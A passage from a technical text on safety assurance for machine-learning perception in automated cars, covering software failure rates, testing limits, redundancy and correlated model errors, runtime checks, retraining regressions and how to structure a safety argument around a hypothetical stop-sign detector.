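The brightening bug fits this description. Suppose a car in one region meets a stop sign surrounded by bright snow once every 2,000 hours on average, and the bug hides the sign every time. The failure rate is 0.0005 per hour, and the chance of at least one failure in 500 hours is about 22%. In a region without snow, the same bug causes no failures. The failure rate therefore depends on both the bug and how the car is used, just as the detector's miss rate depends on how often the sun is low.

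Littlewood and Strigini start from the premise that if a project quantifies its other risks, it is unreasonable to exempt software. The developer should then have to demonstrate that the software meets its numerical limits.

Standards mostly do not rely on such rates. Daniels and Tudor report that, under the aircraft software standard DO-178C, developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, so safety assessments cannot use the level as they would use a hardware failure rate. IEC 61508 is less strict. It recommends probabilistic testing, but its guidance on the method, in Annex D, is only informative.

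Daniels and Tudor defend the stricter position with examples in which past success is a poor guide to future success. A program that adds one to a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and then fail when the counter wraps round to zero on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run correctly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because an hour-long test cannot expose a fault that takes two hours to develop.

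These examples are convincing evidence against a constant failure rate, but they do not show that bugs have no failure frequency. The leap-day bug causes a failure once every four years. Ladkin and Littlewood, on the other side of the dispute, also set strict conditions. Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past inputs, and testers must have detected every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

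The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can know a bug's failure rate well enough to use it, and less about whether the rate exists. The rate hardly matters for a known bug, because the team can correct the code. For unknown bugs, testing the program with the date 29 February is more useful than running it for four years, so the standards are right to put such tests first.

A claim that development methods achieve a given failure rate is weak without evidence for that link. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what building software to a given SIL proves about its dependability. They argue that good practice is evidence about the probability that the software has no faults, which they call its probability of perfection, and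 not evidence for a particular failure rate.

The two kinds of probability can be combined. Suppose a team is 99% sure that the brightening code has no fault, and certain that any fault would spoil at most one image in 1,000. The probability of a spoiled image is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The weak point is the 99%, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how far a good record supports such a figure. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed in all of n comparable projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and 99% requires 98 successes.

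The objections to assigning failure rates to bugs also apply to trained models, because their miss rates depend just as much on the pattern of use. Models seem better suited to statistics mainly because their requirements are looser. A few thousand frames are enough to test a permitted miss rate of 5%, but no practical amount of testing can verify a limit of one failure in 100 million hours for either kind of cause.

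### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If the system just met that limit, testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on large systems in which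 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Such limits are meaningful even though nobody can test them. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Simulation makes it easier to run large numbers of tests, but Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 retrospective that other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether the test equipment correctly recognises a failure. A simulator that never produces snow will not reveal the brightening bug, however long it runs.

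According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. A team that retrains its detector every month will never collect 3 million hours on one version, so to reach that total it would have to argue that hours from earlier versions still count.

#### Using earlier knowledge

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with partial knowledge from before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

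Strong prior confidence in a system can reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount, but then most of the claim rests on that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that an assessor can claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing only if they essentially believed that figure before the test.

Evidence from one operating domain also counts for less in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one domain can replace only about 120 in a new one. A company that moves from Phoenix to Boston, for example, would need new evidence that its system can handle snow.

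#### Using knowledge of the design

Werling and colleagues reduce the testing by examining the parts of the system. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Even the sensor with no misses could fail, so the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss. If they fail independently, the probability is:

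p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

A team that tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

This reduction in testing is justified only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose heavy snow blinds two sensors together once in 10,000 encounters. That adds 0.0001 to the risk, about nine times the calculated value, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. The team needs to know how snow affects each sensor, which it can learn from physics and targeted experiments. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection about separately written versions of a program, arguing that no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at very low failure rates.

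### What qualitative evidence adds

Reasoning about the system can sometimes replace statistics. The brightening calculation takes one pixel value from 0 to 255, so a tester can quickly try all 256 values. If every result is correct, nobody needs a failure rate for the arithmetic, although faults may remain in the timing or in how other code calls the calculation.

The National Academies note that formal proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of change to an image and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Since no one can test every image, qualitative evidence is needed to show which tests matter. Burton wants the team to know what causes the errors and how they are distributed, because later processing can filter out scattered misses more easily than consecutive ones. Burton also expects that a single category of evidence will usually be insufficient,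 whether it concerns the measured failure rate, particular weaknesses, protection during operation or the design.

Hawkins's fog test examines one weakness. It aims to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen model keeps its score at or above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The result is useful only if somebody establishes how much real fog a setting of 0.5 represents and how well people see signs in it.

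Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* offers a way to sort what remains uncertain. It adopts four levels from the economist Sheila Dow:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Events that vary by chance | Whether the next stop sign is in shade |
| 2 | The precision of an estimate | Whether the lower bound is 96.1% or 94.1% |
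| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test images contain the right share of low sun |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure of the problem | Whether the list of conditions has left out something like snow |

A separate scale rates the severity of the uncertainty at each level. It runs from certainty to ignorance. Between them are mild uncertainty, which still allows a precise judgement, and severe uncertainty, which allows only a partial one. A team can know its detection rate to within half a percentage point and still be ignorant at level 4.

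Burton and Herd define the assurance gap as the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates, and find it especially sensitive to levels 3 and 4. More test images of the same kind improve only level 2. The team can improve level 3 by comparing its images with records from the cars' routes. For level 4, it can restrict where the cars drive, watch for surprises in operation, or simplify the task, for example by requiring the cars to detect every obstacle instead of deciding which ones are people.

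Some researchers have proposed combining all such judgements into one confidence score for a whole safety argument. Burton and Herd caution that these scores are themselves uncertain, because people have to choose the numbers that go into them. If the people who wrote an argument overlooked snow, a score of 97% would be no more reliable than their judgement.

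## Which repairs and safeguards work against each class

Once engineers know what class of cause made the detector miss a stop sign, they can rule out many of the possible countermeasures.

| Class of cause | Can work | Does not work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random hardware fault | Error-correcting memory, a second computer, reloading the weights from storage | A code review |
| Systematic fault | Correcting the code, script or process and rebuilding everything it affected | A second computer with the same software |
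| Specification insufficiency | A new requirement, narrower operating conditions | More tests against the old requirement |
| Performance insufficiency | New data and retraining, a different type of sensor, narrower operating conditions | A second copy of the same detector |

If two identical computers process the same frame and only one reports a sign, the mismatch reveals a problem such as a broken chip. With three computers, the car can follow the majority. A bug or a weak model causes no mismatch, because every copy makes the same error.

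### Correcting code and narrowing the operating conditions

Capping the brightened pixels at 255 permanently removes the overflow. The team still has to retest the detector, because the patch changes the images the model receives. If the same faulty code prepared the training images, the model learned from pictures in which bright snow was nearly black, and it may do worse on white snow until the team retrains it. A bug in the training process, such as the one in the script that shifted the boxes, always requires retraining, because correcting the script does not change the weights already in the cars.

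If no requirement covers a situation, the team first has to decide what the car should do in it. For the hand-held sign at the roadworks, the team should write a new requirement and then collect images to match. When snow could cover the signs, the only sound option may be to prohibit automated driving.

Such a restriction has to match the triggering condition. A rule against driving during snowfall would not have stopped the car from missing the sign the next morning, when the sky was clear but snow was still on the sign. The car also needs a reliable way to recognise the condition. Fu and colleagues include misjudged weather in their list of wrong outputs, so the check that enforces a restriction can have insufficiencies too. An operator can rely less on that check by closing an area whenever snow is lying there, but this also prevents some safe trips.

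### Regressions after retraining

Retraining can repair one weakness and create another. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the rate of such flips among the old model's correct answers:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong, given that the old model was right)

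No universal signal predicts which of a language model's answers will flip between versions, so teams have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Google's Gemma-4-12B further training that rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions about scenes from a car's eight cameras. They then put 5,519 questions to both the old and new versions. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4%, with 215 answers going from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong. The old version had answered 4,072 questions correctly, so the negative flip rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, was about 3%.

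The model improved on routine perception and prediction, from 459 to 500 correct answers out of 691, but got worse at predicting hazards in safety-critical scenes, from 542 to 530 out of 659. Rickesh and colleagues conclude that a reward that weights all questions equally lets a model improve on common cases while getting worse on rare, dangerous ones. That is plausible, but a net loss of 12 answers in one of 13 categories could also be due to chance. They propose a larger reward for safety-critical questions but did not test it.

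Flips can be more common when a model has to learn new categories, as a detector does when a country introduces new signs. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added classes to an image classifier. With ordinary retraining, 9.2% of the test images from the original classes went from right to wrong. Their training method, which protects the boundaries between the old classes, reduced this to about 6%. A lower average error doesn't show that an update is safe. In another comparison, ordinary retraining lowered the error on the original classes from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images still flipped from right to wrong.

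Retraining can disrupt parts of the system that nobody changed. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied a driving system in which a perception network passes a list of learned numbers to a driving policy. They retrained the perception network on the same data, changing only its random starting weights. In a simulated right turn into dense traffic, the driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9. The new network did its own task about as well as the old one but represented the scene with different numbers, which the old policy could not use. Retraining the policy raised the score to 99.1, and adding a small layer that translated the new numbers into the old ones raised it to 96.0.

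The stop-sign detector is less exposed to this problem because it outputs labelled boxes, whose meaning stays the same, but retraining may still shift its confidence scores. If the driving software ignores detections below 0.6, and the retrained detector scores distant signs at 0.55 instead of 0.65, the car will react later even though the detector finds the same signs.

The team should repeat the full set of tests, run the complete system in simulation, and examine each negative flip that involves a stop sign. Twenty flips scattered over different roads may be acceptable, but twenty in fog probably mean the update has created a new weakness.

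### Redundancy and shared errors

A second detector can compensate for the first one's misses, but only where it does not miss the same signs. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 1% of signs, and the car stops if either reports one. The probability that both miss a sign is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If detectors A and B each miss 1% of signs and their misses are independent, both miss the same sign in 0.01% of cases, or 100 in a million. If B instead misses 30% of the signs that A misses, the rate is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. That is still lower than the 1% for one detector, but 30 times the rate for independent misses.

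The result also depends on how the car combines the detectors. If it stops only when both report a sign, it misses 1% + 1% − 0.3% = 1.7% of signs, more than with either detector alone. Stopping when either reports a sign avoids this, but the car then reacts to false detections from either one.

#### Independently written programs

A large experiment in 1986 contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of them. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, while Knight and Leveson's statistics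 imply that independent failures would have coincided in about 126.

Different programmers made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

Knight and Leveson had tested one small program. They concluded only that the gain from using multiple versions may be smaller than the independent calculation predicts, not that the technique is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

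Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs, written in three languages by agents built on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In the most common shared mistake, agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

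Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that difference comes from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, without which the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting evidently works well against one bad program but much less well against a mistake that several programs share.

#### Trained models

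Object detectors share errors too, especially when their designs are similar. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several detectors on images from a driving simulator and measured coverage, the share of detections and objects on which at least one model was right.

| Detectors | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.806 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 0.845 |
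| YOLOv8n and FCOS, a different design | 0.922 |
| Five different designs | 0.956 |

No voting rule can correct errors that all the models share, so coverage is an upper limit on the improvement, and the improvement in practice was smaller. Merging every detection from YOLOv8n and FCOS gave a mean average precision of 0.585, slightly above FCOS alone at 0.570 and just below a third model, RetinaNet, at 0.588. When two models disagree, the system can't determine which is right, and accepting both models' detections means accepting their false ones. All the images came from one simulated town, so results on real roads may differ.

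Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched one third of the time. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

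A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it by agreeing on the same wrong answer. These are tests of knowledge, so the size of the effect won't be the same for recognizing road signs.

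#### Different sensors and complete driving systems

A second sensor of a different type is more likely to fail at different times from the first. Low sun blinds a camera but hardly affects a lidar, which could still find a flat plate on a post, although snow on the plate may hinder both. A map of stop signs does not depend on the weather. But if the company built its map by driving with the same detector, the map will lack the signs the detector missed.

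Fu and colleagues compared three complete driving systems in simulation. The most capable, Baidu's Apollo, noticed a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while the less capable Autoware.Auto did so earlier. Switching to whichever system suits the situation could therefore work better than always using the most capable one.

Ordinary majority voting is unsuitable for choosing between driving plans, because different systems can produce different plans that are all acceptable. For example, one may plan to pass a parked van on the left and another to wait behind it. Fu and colleagues propose having the systems evaluate one another's plans and an arbiter then pick the safest, but they had not yet tested this design.

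To use redundancy as evidence, a team has to run both detectors on the same signs and count the signs that both miss in each condition. The overlap in misses could be 30% overall but 90% in snow.

### Runtime checks and false alarms

Runtime checks look for symptoms of trouble while the car is driving, so the same check may catch a problem caused by a bug, a flipped bit or a weak model without showing which of them is responsible.

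| Check | Can detect | Can miss | Typical false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility check | A sign that vanishes from the output 20 metres before the junction | A sign that the detector never reported | A lorry hides the sign for a second |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | A frame unlike the training data, because of snow or the brightening bug | An error on an ordinary-looking frame | A strange scene that the detector handles well |
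| Second type of sensor | A problem that affects only the camera, such as glare | A condition that affects both sensors | An error by the second sensor |

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a plausibility check for a pedestrian detector in a simulator. While a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead, the detector's confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this requirement 31 times without any error message, and the check caught 29 of these failures.

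In the other two runs, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule for that, which is a specification insufficiency. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that no pedestrian may be labelled a statue, but checking it requires knowing what the object really is, and that information is available only in a simulator. On the road, a usable rule would have to rely on something the car can measure, such as whether the "statue" moves.

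The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or 360 needless interventions in 10,000 similar runs. False alarms easily outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 signs, and a check catches 80 of those misses but also raises an alarm at 5% of the signs the detector found. The check would then raise 495 false alarms, about six for every real one.

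The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Yang and Wang describe three options: bring the car to a safe stop, switch to a backup system, or slow down and leave more room. A sensitive check can trigger slight slowing, because slowing unnecessarily does little harm, but hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so it needs a check that is seldom wrong. Delaying the response to filter out false alarms is also risky, as Uber's one-second delay in Tempe showed.

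A safeguard built from data can have the same kind of gap as the model it protects. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a method that uses recorded examples to estimate which real situations could have produced a given perception output. Without the method, 45 of 54 simulated drives ended unsafely. With it, 33 of those 45 ended safely. In the other 12, the method's estimate did not include the real situation.

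### A hardware fault in a battery estimator

In a case study, Skoglund and colleagues examined how a hardware fault affects a learned component. They used an existing network that estimates a battery's charge, reading 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature for each estimate, and ran it on recorded data from a battery discharging at 25 °C. In each experiment they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge. They tested 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 combinations of input, bit and value, and compared the estimates with those from the undamaged data.

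Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The bits that set a number's magnitude mattered most. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and if bit 11 is stuck at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6 but a reading of 0.8 is unchanged. This fault in the voltage input therefore had little effect until the charge fell below about 44%, and a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

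The size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature errors changed the estimates least. An engineer could not have predicted this from the data alone, because it presumably happened because the network gives temperature less weight.

A range check would catch the reading of 1.6, because no valid input exceeds 1, but it would miss bit 3 stuck at 0, which makes every reading practically zero and so still within range. To detect that fault, the software could compare each reading with the previous one, or the measured voltage with the measured current.

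Skoglund and colleagues provide good evidence that the network needs protection from faulty inputs, but they had not yet tested the simple monitor they propose. If the monitor receives the same corrupted voltage as the network, one fault could defeat both, so the monitor should have its own measurement. The experiments also covered only discharging, although overcharging is one of the main dangers, and they measured how much the estimates changed rather than how far they were from the battery's true charge.

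### Monitoring cars in use

Even a well-tested detector will encounter conditions that nobody listed, and it does not log the signs it misses. Fleet operators need other signals to find these misses, such as a human takeover, hard braking, or a sign on the map that the detector did not report. *AdaptAV* (2026) uses a larger model in the cloud to flag errors by the small model in the car. In its example, both models were trained on the same Waymo dataset, so a gap in that dataset could make both miss the same sign.

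Conditions on the road also change after release, which engineers call drift. Skoglund and colleagues therefore call for continuous checks that the assumptions behind the training data still hold. A team can do some of these checks without knowing the correct output for each frame, for example by comparing the share of low-sun frames on the road with the share in its test set.

Retraining a model to handle drift need not harm its performance on older cases. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) retrained a detector of abnormal vehicle data on a mix of old and new examples in a 60/40 ratio. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on the new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on the old. The researchers already had the correct labels, but a fleet operator has to pay people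 to label new recordings.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers this stage. In it, ISO deals with collecting field data, evaluating the risk, retraining, repeating the validation and approval, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. Suppose reports show that the detector misses stop signs with flashing lights around the edge at night. The team could then proceed as follows:

1. Keep the cars away from these signs at night, or require a human to drive there.
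2. Classify the failure and trace its cause. A wrong exposure setting in the camera software needs a patch, while a lack of training images needs new data.
3. Add the condition to the requirements and the list of known scenarios, and estimate how often cars will meet it.
4. Make the repair and compare the old and new versions case by case, including in daylight and snow.
5. Lift the restriction only for cars with the version that passed.

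The team should also check what else the flashing lights might affect, such as the detection of traffic lights or emergency vehicles, and find out why no earlier report mentioned these signs. If the cars record an event only when the map and the detector disagree, and the map lacks the new signs, the team cannot use months without a report to estimate how often the detector missed them.

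## How to build the safety argument from separate parts

A safety argument must state which claim each test result, code review and driving restriction supports. For the stop-sign detector, a boundary test supports a claim about the brightening code, while a detection rate supports a claim about the model. The argument therefore needs separate branches for faults and insufficiencies. It also needs a claim that the branches together cover every relevant cause, because both can be sound and still miss one.

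### The top claim and its branches

The top claim might be that the stop-sign detector causes no unreasonable risk when the car drives itself on the specified UK roads. Nobody can judge that claim without its context, which includes the software version, the weights file, the car's computer, the input space, requirements SR1 to SR3, and how the car uses the detections. The team also has to state here whether the input space includes signs with snow on them.

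| Claim | What the team has to support | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Faults:** the risk from random hardware faults and systematic faults is acceptably low | The computer handles memory and processor faults | Failure rates, fault-injection tests |
| | The deployed code follows its design | Reviews, boundary tests, comparison with a reference implementation |
| | The training scripts and tools worked as designed | Counts of images read, label checks, tool tests |
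| **Insufficiencies:** the risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptably low | The requirements cover the situations the car will meet | Safety analysis, records of the roads |
| | The data represent those situations | Coverage analysis, independent labels |
| | The model meets the requirements | Detection rates for each condition |
| **Coverage:** every relevant cause falls under one of these branches or under a named argument elsewhere | Each part of the detector has an owner for each class of cause | A table of owners, past failures sorted by cause |

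The coverage claim leaves cyberattacks and driver misuse to other arguments, which the team has to name in the claim. To support the rest of the claim, the team can draw up a grid. The rows list every part of the detector and every program that helped to produce it, including the labelling tool. The columns list the classes of cause. Each cell should contain a claim and the name of the person responsible for it, so an empty cell shows a gap in the argument. The grid won't show a part that nobody listed, so the team should also check that every past failure it knows of, including those at other companies, fits in a cell.

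The branches depend on each other. A detection rate measured on an office computer applies to the car only if the fault branch shows that the deployed detector gives the same outputs within a tolerance. A correction to the brightening code makes the model's earlier test results out of date. Each dependence should appear as an assumption in one branch and a claim in the other.

### The assumption that someone else deals with faults

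*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* contains a detailed version of the insufficiency branch. Its top claim, G1, is Burton's safety contract. Five claims support the strategy, which is to show that the developers have found the causes of insufficiencies and either minimised them or limited their effects.

| Claim | What the developers have to show | Question about the detector |
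| --- | --- | --- |
| G2, requirements | The requirements are complete and consistent, and the model's limits are known well enough for the rest of the car to compensate | Do the requirements include or exclude snow? |
| G3, data | The images suit the input space and the labels are accurate | Do images from Germany represent UK roads? |
| G4, design | The type of model, training measures, safeguards and tools are adequate | Is the resolution high enough for a distant, half-covered sign? |
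| G5, evaluation | The trained model meets its requirements | Does it find signs in fog? |
| G6, operation | The developers can detect and correct new insufficiencies without unacceptable losses elsewhere | Did retraining for snow make fog worse? |

An explicit assumption, A3, leaves faults to another strategy, as Hawkins also does in the BSI use case.

The team has to discharge each assumption, which means supporting it as a claim in another argument. Hawkins indicates that this support comes from ISO 26262, which ISO/PAS 8800 requires the project to fulfil in order to argue that random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" pose no unreasonable risk. The assumption and the claim have to match in software version, hardware and operating conditions. If the fault branch covers version 4.1 of the software but the team tested the model with version 4.2, the assumption is unsupported.

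The exact wording of assumptions also affects which faults the argument covers. Suppose a script on an office computer attaches labels to the wrong images. Hawkins's assumption covers only systematic faults in the car's execution platform, so it does not leave this bug to be handled elsewhere. But the use case concentrates on insufficiencies, so it may not address the bug either. In Burton and Herd's structure, A3 excludes all systematic faults, but claim G4.4 includes confidence in the development tools, so the same bug may be both excluded and included.

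Guidance on faults can, in turn, leave out performance insufficiencies. MISRA, a British group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, published guidelines on automotive safety arguments in 2019. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), those guidelines cover only the argument that ISO 26262 requires. A company that combines them with Burton and Herd's structure has both branches of the argument but still has to write its own coverage claim.

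### AMLAS and Annex B

A team can base the insufficiency branch on an existing method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) pairs development work with argument patterns, which are reusable structures with blanks for project details. The method has six stages, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage because of what it finds in a later one.

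| Stage | Work | Result for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Record the requirements that the vehicle's safety analysis gives the component | SR1 to SR3 |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | Set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then collect and check three separate datasets | UK signs only, with the whole sign inside each box |
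| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and log the decisions | Reasons for the chosen model and tools |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the model on data that its developers have not seen | Results in fog and poor light |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test it in realistic scenarios and plan for wrong inputs and outputs | A response when a tracked sign disappears |

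The AMLAS pattern for stage 1 assumes that the vehicle's safety analysis set the component's requirements correctly, and Hawkins and colleagues state that the safety case for the overall system has to support this assumption. Suppose the vehicle team derived SR1's 95% by treating misses in successive frames as independent. The car could then still drive past snowy signs even if the detector team supported every claim in its own argument.

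The fault branch must supply evidence for two claims that AMLAS does little to support. First, the claim about the development process rests on the model development log, which includes a justification of the tools. The log can record why engineers chose a training library without showing that their own script loaded the images correctly. Second, AMLAS includes a claim that the test computer represents the one in the vehicle, but leaves the user to support it.

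Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 contains an example argument. In the August 2024 draft, the annex consists of a pattern for supervised learning and examples of how to increase confidence in an assumption, a strategy and a piece of evidence. The team can deal with the training scripts under clause 15, which covers confidence in development frameworks and tools.

### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point marks a place in the argument where the team has to justify its confidence. It keeps the safety argument, which links claims to evidence, apart from the reasons for trusting those links. Burton and Herd describe three types:

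- **Context:** is the background information valid? For example, does the list of weather conditions match UK roads?
- **Evidence:** can the reader trust this result, and is it appropriate? For example, Hawkins's images came from a different camera, so the team has to show that it performs comparably.
- **Inference:** do the supporting claims justify the claim above them?

At each point, the team gives grounds for believing the assertion, lists the remaining doubts, and explains why they are small enough to accept.

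The BSI use case contains an inference that needs this treatment. The score that combines SR1 to SR3 measures a sign's position by how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. To justify this for SR3, the team has to show that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the overlap too poor for the score. Hawkins has this the wrong way round and proposes showing that an overlap too poor for the score also violates the distance requirement.

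The detector could reach an overlap of 0.90 and still violate SR3. If a sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide and high, and the predicted box measures 21 pixels each way, the overlap is 91%, which is very good. But a car that judges distance from the size of the box would place the sign about 3.8 metres too close, over three times the permitted error.

One safeguard can need all three types. Burton and Herd examine a check that detects unfamiliar inputs to a pedestrian detector. Its context is doubtful because nobody can define "unfamiliar" precisely. The evidence is weak because such inputs are rare, so they suggest dedicated tests with synthetic images. The inference is uncertain because unfamiliar inputs may cause only some of the errors. Targeted experiments could establish whether that is so.

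### Four ways the argument fails

#### Neither branch covers a cause

The team responsible for faults checks the software in the car, and the machine-learning team checks the data and the model. Neither team checks the training program, so both can miss a bug that makes it skip certain files. An assessor can find such a gap by following one image from the camera that took it to the finished weights and asking who checked each program on the way. The assessor can also suppose that a particular bug exists and ask which claims in the safety argument would then be false. If all the claims could still be true, the argument does not cover that bug.

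The correction adds a claim about the training tools, with a named owner and its own evidence, such as a count of the images read.

#### Both branches count the same test

Suppose the detector finds 96% of signs in a large road test. Engineers cite this result in the insufficiency branch to support the detection rate, and in the fault branch to show that the preprocessing has no serious bugs. If the test contained no bright snow, it missed both the brightening bug and the detector's weakness on snowy signs.

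A test may support two claims, but it isn't two independent reasons for confidence. If two independent tests each had a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that both mislead would be 0.25%. If both claims rely on the same test, the chance that both are wrongly supported is 5%. An assessor can number each report, search for numbers that appear in both branches, and check what evidence each branch would have without the shared report. Here the fault branch would have none, so it needs a boundary test and a code review.

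#### The team relabels a bug as an accepted limitation

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report the detector's known insufficiencies to the developers of the wider system. This creates a risk that the team will list "reduced detection in bright snow" in that report, show that the average rate still meets SR1, and never look for a cause. If the cause is the overflow, the team will have accepted a defect it could have removed by capping the pixel values.

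The assessor should be suspicious of any accepted limitation if there is no record that the team searched for its cause. A limitation that first appeared with a software update, or that disappears when engineers run the reference implementation, is probably a bug. So is one that begins at an exact threshold, such as a pixel value of 216. The team has to move the entry to the fault branch, correct the code and repeat the affected tests. It should also withdraw the old risk estimate, because the same bug may have caused the system to miss pedestrians in white coats.

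#### A process certificate takes the place of test results

A supplier might cite a certificate that its development process complies with ISO 26262 as evidence that its model finds stop signs. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that merely collecting the documents that standards require produces a sound argument. They also warn against gathering evidence before planning the argument, because the argument then tends to fit whatever evidence is available.

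An assessor can start from the claim that the model's detection rate exceeds 95% and look for a measured result for the installed version. A process certificate gives no detection rate, so it cannot establish that claim, but it can support the fault branch of the argument or strengthen confidence at a claim point. AMLAS uses process evidence this way. It attaches the arguments about data management and learning to claim points, and also requires verification results for each safety requirement. The supplier has to provide those results.

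### When nobody knows the root cause

Some investigations end without finding a cause. In the hypothetical retraining example, the improved models still missed 49 of 200 half-covered signs. The team may be able to argue that the car is safe anyway if they limit the effect of the weakness, state what they do not know, and restrict how people use the car.

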